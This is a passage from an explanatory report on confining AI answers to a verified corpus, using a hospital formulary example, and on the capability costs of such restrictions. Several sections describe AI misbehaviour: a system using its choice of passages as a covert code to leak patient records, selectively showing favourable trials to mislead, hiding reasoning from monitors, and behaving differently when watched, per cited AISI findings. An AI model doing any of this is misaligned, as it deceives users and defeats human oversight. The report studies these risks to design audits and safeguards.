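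The answers also describe a world in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the right prediction under this training is 6, but the actual profit is then

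0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of answers that people do read would instead predict 10.5. This prediction would be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and it would have raised the profit by 75%.

A verified corpus mostly avoids this problem because reading most of its sentences does not affect whether they are true. For example, reading a drug's renal dose does not change the correct dose. Forecasts are an exception because people may act on them. If the system keeps showing a notice that a drug may run short, wards may stockpile the drug and cause the shortage.

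### Counting the possible answers

A choice among N passages carries at most log2 N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Choice | Possible outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 |
| One of 5,000 sentences | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| One of a million passages | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Five different passages from a million, in order | about 10^30 | 99.7 |
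| 100 tokens of free text, with a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^500 | 1,661 |

The number of passages a system can choose from limits how finely it can adapt an answer to its reader. It also limits how much information the system can secretly send out, for example by using its choice of passages as a code to pass patient records to an accomplice. A system that answers 100,000 questions a year, each with one sentence from a handbook of 5,000, could send at most 1.2 million bits, or about 150 kilobytes. If only four sentences plausibly fit each question, and any other choice would look odd, the limit falls to 25 kilobytes, which is still enough for many patients' records.

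Bits are a poor measure of harm because they depend on the number of alternatives, not on the consequences of choosing one. If a nurse asks whether two drugs are safe together, a false "yes" carries one bit and can kill the patient. The choice between a sentence that gives a dose of 10 mg and one that gives 5 mg also carries one bit.

### Ten trials, of which the reader sees four

Suppose the corpus contains accurate, approved reports of ten trials of a drug, four favorable and six not. A system biased toward the drug shows only the four favorable reports. Every sentence it shows is true and correctly attributed, so exact comparison with the corpus finds nothing wrong.

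Economists have studied this kind of persuasion for decades. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. His main result is easiest to see with a simple case. Suppose the product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, which the salesman can prove:

1. A salesman with a grade 5 product shows the proof, because it is the best possible news.
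2. A buyer who sees no proof concludes that the grade is at most 4.
3. A salesman with a grade 4 product now gains by showing the proof, because silence would make the buyer expect something worse on average.
4. The same reasoning applies to grades 3 and 2, so only a grade 1 product gives the salesman no reason to speak.

Milgrom proves that when both sides reason in this way, the buyer's skepticism forces the salesman to disclose everything that would change the purchase.

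The result requires a buyer who knows what the salesman wants, can tell when he is withholding something, and can take in all the facts. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can absorb only some of them, the salesman may report just the most favorable ones. The buyer then assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported.

The trials show how much these conditions matter. Suppose a trial comes out favorable with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.3 if it does not, and the reader starts out thinking both equally likely. For a reader who takes the four trials to be the only ones, the odds that the drug works are

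(0.8 / 0.3)^4 ≈ 51 to 1

For a reader who works out that the other six trials were unfavorable, the odds are

(0.8 / 0.3)^4 × (0.2 / 0.7)^6 ≈ 0.028 to 1

Two other readers fall in between.

| What the reader believes about the four trials | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| They are the only trials | 98% |
| There were ten, and the screen has room for only four | 74% |
| There were either four or ten, equally likely, and the system shows every favorable one | 67% |
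| There were ten, and the system shows every favorable one | 3% |

The screen has room for only four trials and would look the same if all ten had been favorable, so the reader learns only that at least four were. The reader who is unsure how many trials there were is also skeptical and calculates correctly. That reader's estimates would be right on average over many drugs, but the estimate for this drug is far too high.

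Selective omission is harder to detect when users don't know how much evidence exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes give inconclusive results. The seller can stay silent about a bad result because the buyer cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. Searches also sometimes miss relevant passages by accident, so users may not be able to tell when a retrieval system has left one out deliberately.

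*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an expert who can run extra experiments in private and hide the results. If the reader knows how many experiments the expert could have run, the expert can prove that nothing is missing by running that many and reporting them all. If the reader doesn't know, they may still suspect an honest expert of hiding results. The paper cites a real case of selective reporting, in which Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

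The size of the corpus also matters. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) cites Rappoport's result that a reader responds less favorably to a sender who probably holds more evidence. The same four trials should therefore persuade less if they come from a large library than from a short leaflet.

### When a skeptical reader can still be influenced

A sender who must report everything can still have influence. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of any investigation, but may choose which investigation to run. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

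An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get 60 by designing one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, because half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation but still cannot do better by ignoring its results.

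Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains in this way under two conditions. The sender must have something they would want to share if it were true, and the receiver must clearly prefer one option when given no information. Here, the prosecutor would want to share proof of guilt, and the judge would clearly prefer to acquit without any information.

In a system restricted to a corpus, the rule that matches questions to passages plays the part of the investigation. Suppose a drug suits 30 of every 100 patients, and the system can tell which ones. It recommends the drug by showing a certain passage. The nurse knows the system's rule and gives the drug if at least a share q of the patients for whom the passage appears are suited to it. The largest number of patients for whom the system can get the drug given is then

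30 / q

With q = 0.5 this is 60 patients, half of whom should not have the drug. With q = 0.9 it is 33, about three of whom should not. The system therefore has little influence over a reader who demands strong evidence. But this calculation works only if the nurse knows the rule for picking passages, and even a language model's developers usually don't know what rule it follows.

### How readers respond in practice

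Real readers are less skeptical than the ones in these models, though a warning helps. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, but it should have made no difference if people had already been fully skeptical. Telling people which side the model would argue gave no significant further benefit.

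A rule against falsehoods also reduces persuasion but does not eliminate it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points, and the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those remaining false claims may account for part of the remaining effect, and some of the drop may come from conversations in which the model declined to argue its side. In both experiments, the models wrote their own sentences and could respond to objections, so a system that can only quote would probably persuade less.

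Selection and order can also mislead other AI systems. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful fragments about news events into series of posts that hinted at a rumor without stating it. Some posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and later ones reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. Across 1,090 rumors, 12 of the 14 models tested accepted the unsupported claim more than 65% of the time.

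The order of the posts contributed to this effect. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumors, acceptance reached 77.0% with the full method and fell when Hu and colleagues left out the step that arranged the posts. They used a language model to compose the posts, so they had more freedom than a system that can only quote. Still, five approved passages in a well-chosen order might lead a reader to a conclusion that none of them states.

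### Ways to limit the choice

Shrinking the corpus makes it easier for people to review each answer against likely questions. It does little to reduce the information a choice can carry, because halving the corpus removes only one bit. It also removes useful answers, and even if only two remain, the choice between them may be the most harmful one.

A hospital could use a keyword search such as BM25, instead of the language model, to select passages. That program has no aims, and anyone can recompute its ranking. However, it may accidentally leave out the six unfavorable trials if their wording differs from the question's. Whoever sets its constants or writes the passages can still influence what it finds.

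A second language model could review the selection, but it might make the same mistake. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, acceptance of the rumors stayed above 50% when five models voted or when another model reviewed their reports along with the posts. A program that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim worked better, raising the accuracy of decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Such a check would not help with the ten trials, because each favorable report does support the drug. A reviewer would have to search the corpus to notice the six missing trials.

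Auditors can look for a bias over many answers. Suppose an impartial system would put a favorable trial first in 40% of answers. An excess of d above that rate reaches two standard deviations of chance variation when the number of answers is

n = 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 / d²

If the system does so in 60% of answers, the auditors need only 24 answers, but if it does so in 42%, they need 2,400. They also need to know what an impartial system would show, which is harder to establish for most questions than for a set of trials. A system that misleads only on a few important questions could pass any audit that measures only averages.

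Restricting a model's output does not change its aims or reasoning, so auditors also have to account for the possibility that it hides its reasons. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its pre-release tests of new models indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

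A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though AISI did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use. Picking a passage takes far less work than solving such a problem, so a model could probably weigh which trials to show without writing anything that an auditor could read. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, so their behavior could look better in an audit than it is in everyday use.

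Linking passages so that the software always shows them together, as with a dose and its exception, works whatever the model's aims are. For the ten trials, a shield would release either all ten reports or none. If ten reports are too long for the screen, the software can print "4 of 10 trials shown" so the reader knows some are missing. In the example, if only four fit, a reader who sees that notice and distrusts the selection is still at 74%. A one-sentence approved summary stating that four of the ten trials were favorable would bring the reader to 3%. The pharmacist has to update the linked reports and the summary whenever a new trial enters the corpus.

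## What the restriction costs in capability

The safeguards described so far limit what a system can say, which makes it less capable even when nothing goes wrong. Requiring answers in a fixed form, such as a passage number, can make a model reason less well. Fixed content rules out every answer that the corpus doesn't contain. A system that declines when the corpus has no answer also rejects questions that an unrestricted model would have answered correctly. Developers can avoid most of the loss from a fixed form, but the other losses are inherent in the strategy.

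### How a fixed form affects reasoning

The dispute over form began with software that needs answers in a format such as JSON. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models school mathematics problems and asked for answers in either ordinary text or a JSON object with set fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of the problems in ordinary text and 49.3% in JSON. LLaMA-3-8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed.

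One cause was that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when asked in JSON mode to join the last letters of several words, always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. But a fixed format sometimes improved results. Gemini 1.5 Flash got much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases when it had to answer in JSON, and Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers reduced its errors. Picking a passage from a numbered list resembles the diagnosis task, although working out which passage suits a patient may take several steps of reasoning.

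*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves that a strict output format can limit what a model can compute. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential computation per token. It can do more by writing out intermediate steps, but if it must immediately give one of a finite list of answers, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve.

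Suppose a model has a map of one-way railway lines and must say whether a route leads from one station to another. A model that may write out its steps first can solve this problem for maps of every size. Most researchers believe the problem lies outside TC⁰, and if they are right, no such model can do this when it must answer "yes" or "no" immediately.

A verified corpus is also a finite list, so the proof covers a system that must answer directly with a sentence from the formulary. But the proof concerns problems whose size grows without limit, so it doesn't give an error rate for a question about one short entry. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the model regains the lost power if the rule lets it reason freely before giving a permitted answer. In their tests, switching between free and constrained writing raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

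### Why it helps to reason first

Requiring a format can lower a model's accuracy through the request in the prompt or through the mask that enforces it. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately by testing six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6.

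Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed almost as well with the request as without it. All three are small or fast versions, so their results provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 nano did perform worse with the mask in formats other than JSON. On mathematics problems in XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think its training had prepared it only for JSON.

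Requiring a format hurt the open models mostly by changing how much they wrote. The formatted output was shorter than the free-text output in 71% of about 110,000 pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong in a format. That share exceeded 40% where the format shortened or lengthened the output most.

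If the model reasons freely before the constraint begins, its reasoning is already in the context and it only has to express its conclusion. Lee and colleagues tested this by having models answer in ordinary text and reformat the answer in a second step. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. A hidden reasoning phase raised accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowered it in 11.

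Solving the problem first and packaging the answer afterward also helped very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared several ways of getting valid JSON from four models that could run on a laptop. The models answered 40.7% of questions correctly with this approach, and 26.8% when they had to fill in the answer directly. The trial used only 20 examples per type of task.

A hospital can use this method by letting the model work through the nurse's question in a hidden draft and then return only a passage number. This avoids most of the loss in capability caused by a fixed form, but the nurse waits longer for an answer.

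### A proof that sound constraints do no harm

The section on constrained decoding introduced the proof by Nguyen and colleagues that a mask does no harm if the rule is sound, meaning that it allows the correct answer. Masking divides the probability of a permitted answer by Z, a product that is never more than 1. If P is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without the mask, after the same prompt and reasoning, then

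accuracy with the mask = P / Z if the rule allows the correct answer, and 0 if it does not

If the mask blocks any token the model might have chosen by mistake on the way to the correct answer, Z is less than 1 and accuracy rises. The same is true when there are several correct answers and the rule allows all of them, because the mask cannot lower the probability of any of them.

Matched comparisons support the proof. When Nguyen and colleagues gave open models the same prompt with and without the mask, the models almost always did as well or better with it. The largest gains came from rules about the answer itself. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, Llama-3-8B scored 53.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only JSON. It scored 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but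 answered "oya", an error the stricter rule corrected by making it supply the missing letter.

Lee and colleagues scored answers differently from Nguyen and colleagues, which may explain why they attribute a small loss to the mask rather than gains like these. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not follow the requested format exactly. Gemma-2-9B therefore solved none of the school mathematics problems in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one, because almost none of its unmasked output was valid. Lee and colleagues instead searched badly formatted output for the answer, so fixing the format with a mask did not raise the score. Their scoring suits output read by a person, but the stricter scoring is more realistic for a system in which software looks up a passage number.

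The same distinction matters for the main experiment in *The Constraint Tax*, which used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. A strict JSON rule raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. But software could not use many of the correct answers given without the rule. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The greater danger is that errors become harder to notice, because wrong answers in a valid format rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of outputs.

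Another experiment by Ray looks like a counterexample to the proof. A small model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without the mask, but 91.5% were correct without it and 48.0% with it. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking alone cannot explain this drop. If the model's unrestricted output already satisfies the rule, a mask that allows everything the rule allows has almost nothing to block. More likely, either the software enforced something stricter than the stated rule, such as a particular order or spacing, or the prompts differed. Ray also found that another model's accuracy depended on which software ran it. A hospital should therefore test the complete system with its mask, because the proof covers only an ideal mask.

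### When the corpus lacks the answer

Restricting outputs to a corpus often excludes the correct answer, whereas a format rule rarely does, because it usually leaves the content of the answer free. If the formulary doesn't cover a drug, the formula gives an accuracy of zero for questions about it, no matter how accurate the model would be without the restriction.

If the corpus can answer 80% of a hospital's questions, no model restricted to it can answer more than 80% correctly. Once the system is close to that limit, the hospital gains little by buying a better model. As unrestricted models improve, the hospital gives up more correct answers every year unless the corpus grows too.

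A model may fail to choose the right answer even when the corpus expresses it in other words. Nguyen and colleagues had four models label film reviews as positive or negative, then banned those two words and allowed ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, and the other three models lost between 5.6 and 9.2 points. The prompt still asked for the banned words, so listing the substitutes in it might have reduced the loss.

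Suppose nurses ask 1,000 questions and the formulary contains answers to 800 of them. For those 800, a restricted system gives 745 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and abstains 40 times. For the other 200, it abstains 190 times and shows an unsuitable sentence 10 times. An unrestricted system answers all 1,000 questions and is right 900 times and wrong 100 times. These figures are invented to illustrate the comparison.

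| | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 745 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 100 |
| Abstentions | 230 | 0 |
| Coverage | 77% | 100% |
| Right, out of all questions | 74.5% | 90% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 3.2% | 10% |

The restriction prevents 75 wrong answers and loses 155 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores such systems by

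utility = ((1 − t) × right answers − t × wrong answers) / all questions

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets higher when errors are more harmful. An abstention scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. The two systems score the same at t = 155/230, or about 0.67. At t = 0.5, the unrestricted system scores 0.40 and the restricted one scores 0.36. At t = 0.9, the restricted system scores 0.05 and the unrestricted one scores 0, the same as a system that never answers.

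Counting an abstention as zero somewhat overstates how well the restricted system performs, because a nurse who gets no answer has to phone the pharmacist or guess. Some abstentions are also unnecessary. When Thakur and colleagues prompted models to answer only from the supplied context, the models declined to answer many *Minecraft* questions whose answers were in the corpus.

### The risk-coverage curve

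The example is unfair to the unrestricted system, which could also decline questions when it is unsure. Researchers call this selective prediction, an idea that *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1957. The system gives each answer a confidence score and shows only answers that score above a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

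risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. The risk-coverage curve plots the two at every threshold. The area under the curve summarizes it, and a smaller area is better. If the confidence scores are unrelated to which answers are right, the curve is flat, because raising the threshold removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

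*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) measured such a curve for a retrieval system on questions with deliberately biased evidence. The last two columns here show its results converted to answers per 1,000 questions.

| Coverage | Risk | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.4% | 526 | 474 |
| 80% | 38.0% | 496 | 304 |
| 50% | 22.0% | 390 | 110 |

Lowering coverage from 100% to 80% removes 170 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Lowering it further to 50% removes another 194 wrong answers and 106 right ones, so the number of right answers lost per wrong answer removed roughly triples. When a standard relevance score replaced the paper's confidence score, lowering coverage barely changed the error rate, because the system often gave wrong answers high scores.

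A system that abstains in a fixed way has only one point on the graph, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage. In the hospital example, the unrestricted system would have to drop its 230 least confident answers to match the restricted system's 77%. If these included 80 of its 100 errors, its risk would be 20/770, or 2.6%, lower than the restricted system's 3.2%. If it dropped answers at random, its risk would stay at 10%. A hospital that wants only a low error rate should make this comparison before restricting outputs, but a confidence threshold would not guarantee that nurses see only approved text.

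Measurements of a research assistant called Munin show that a restriction can be a good or a bad trade-off. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) gave Munin 199 multiple-choice biology questions whose source papers were all in its corpus. The table shows the results with the language model Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote its own answers and could draw on its memory throughout.

| What the model had besides its memory | Coverage | Right, out of all questions | Risk |
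|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 38.7% | 59.7% |
| Five retrieved documents | 50.2% | 21.1% | 58.0% |
| Tools to search and read the corpus | 72.4% | 66.3% | 8.3% |
| The same tools and web access | 92.5% | 87.4% | 5.4% |

With five retrieved documents, coverage fell by almost half and the risk barely changed. The model declined questions because the documents did not contain the answers, even though it could have answered some from memory. Tools for searching and reading whole papers worked far better.

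Keeping those tools but blocking the web lowered accuracy by 21 points, mostly because the model declined to answer more questions. It declined 55 questions without the web and answered 41 of them correctly with it. The restriction did not lower the risk. Since every source paper was in the corpus, the model must often have failed to find or use the right passage. The comparison favors the web in one respect, because someone had already published the answer to every question.

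Fischer and colleagues also removed the source papers for 50 questions and kept the web blocked. Accuracy fell from 54% to 4%. Of the 27 questions the model had answered correctly before, it now declined to answer 24, answered 2 correctly and got 1 wrong. The model behaved as a confined system should, but users lost almost all of its useful answers to these questions.

### What no fixed corpus can contain

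Adding texts can fill some gaps, but some kinds of answer cannot exist in a corpus before someone asks the question. A system that may only repeat approved text cannot do the following:

- Combine sources into a new conclusion. One entry might say that drug A blocks a certain liver enzyme, and another that this enzyme breaks down drug B. The system can show both sentences, but it can't state that drug A may raise the level of drug B.
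- Adapt advice to a case. If the dose is 2 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 17 kg needs 34 mg, but the formulary is unlikely to list every weight.
- Write new code. The system can return an approved program but cannot change it to read a user's file.
- Prove a new theorem, because a proof that is already in the corpus is not new.

The model can still reason about such questions in a hidden draft, but it has no permitted way to state the result. Patients who don't fit the standard advice lose the most. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) collects such questions from published case reports, each about what to do next at a confusing point in a patient's treatment.

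Letting a system adapt its answers also leads to errors. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a test by *The Times* of GOV.UK Chat, a British government service. The tester asked how a rise in income from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect someone's tax-free childcare, and the service reportedly replied that the person would still be eligible. Eligibility depends on expected adjusted net income, not salary alone, so the service needed more information to answer correctly. A system that could only quote would have shown the eligibility rule and left the calculation to the parent.

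Calculations allow a compromise in which a pharmacist approves the formula and the wording around it, and ordinary software inserts the child's weight and calculates the dose. The dose may not appear in the corpus, but it follows from a formula the pharmacist has checked, so the hospital guarantees the method instead of each answer.

### Approving texts in advance or checking each output

Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and tests whether every step follows from fixed rules. The proof can be new, and its author doesn't have to be reliable. If the checker works correctly, it never accepts a faulty proof.

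A system confined to the existing literature would have had to abstain on the invariant subspace problem, which was open for decades before mathematicians were able to accept an answer in December 2026. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. The company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

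Computer checking can also be stricter than human approval. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. AI agents produced the computer-checked version in 24 days, and the work exposed errors, most of them minor, in published arguments.

A proof checker is a runtime shield that applies an exact rule and can accept infinitely many outputs, so it avoids the loss of capability that comes with a finite list. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

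Few other fields have such a checker, because it requires a formal definition of a correct answer and a mechanical test for it. Programming comes closest, since software can check code against a specification, but someone must write the specification first. Dantas and colleagues found in their review that writing formal rules was the main bottleneck.

In medicine, even a perfect specification would not let a program verify every answer. Whether 5 mg is the right dose in renal impairment depends on how patients respond, which doctors learn from trials and cannot derive from axioms. A program can check that 2 mg per kilogram comes to 34 mg for a 17 kg patient, but not that this dose is safe. In law, the answer may depend on a ruling that a court has not yet made.

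Where no exact checker exists, developers can ask people to approve text or use a judge, which misses some violations and wrongly blocks some answers (see the section on runtime shields). Approving text in advance takes less time when the same answers serve many users. If a pharmacist needs one minute to read each sentence or answer, a handbook of 5,000 sentences takes about 83 hours, while the answers to 100,000 questions a year would take about 1,670 hours. The advantage shrinks if the handbook changes often or if most questions need their own answer.

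### Costs in deployed systems

GOV.UK Chat is a large public example of retrieval confinement. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system, the service uses only content from the government's website and tells the language model to ignore its training data. The model still words the answers itself. More than 10,000 people tried the service in two pilots.

Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* gives GOV.UK Chat's accuracy as 90%, up from 76% in an early benchmark. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the service useful and 64% were satisfied overall. *UK's AI chatbot proves smarter but hits a fundamental tech wall* (2026) reports that the service answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only answered questions, the service accurately answered about 79% of questions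 within its scope.

Users also had to wait for answers. The Register's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve* puts the average response time at 10.7 seconds and attributes the delay to more powerful models, so the restriction is not the main cause. But the safeguards make the wait harder to ease. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that users liked seeing the start of an answer while the model wrote the rest. Offering this would mean redesigning some of the safety guardrails. The same problem affects any safeguard that must check the whole answer before releasing it.

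Medical systems with several stages can be slower. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about long COVID from several collections of evidence. It took a median of 29 seconds in internal tests. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that links answers to evidence in patients' records. Rewriting the answer in three steps made the system 9.5 times slower, and its developers warn that this may rule it out where time is short. Munin took 96 seconds per question when it searched only its corpus, compared with 8 seconds for the same model answering from memory.

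Software can do much of the work of building a corpus. *GUIDE* (2026) tested a system that helps experts write clinical guidelines, using 12 sets of studies behind four British guidelines on eye disease. Searching the literature and screening the results took about 85 minutes per set, including 17 minutes of human work. Drafting the recommendations took another 38 minutes per question. The drafts agreed with the published recommendations in 91.67% of cases, so an expert still has to read every draft to find the ones that disagree.

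A corpus needs maintenance after the texts are added. When Fischer and colleagues audited the papers that scientists had uploaded to Munin, software flagged 22.4% of the records for having the wrong title. Manual review showed that 30% to 40% of the flags were mistaken, so roughly 13% to 16% of the records had wrong titles. An automatic check now runs every 15 minutes and moves suspect records out of the searchable corpus, and a person reviews them every week. Until that review, the system can't use a paper that was removed by mistake, and it may have to decline questions it could have answered with that paper.
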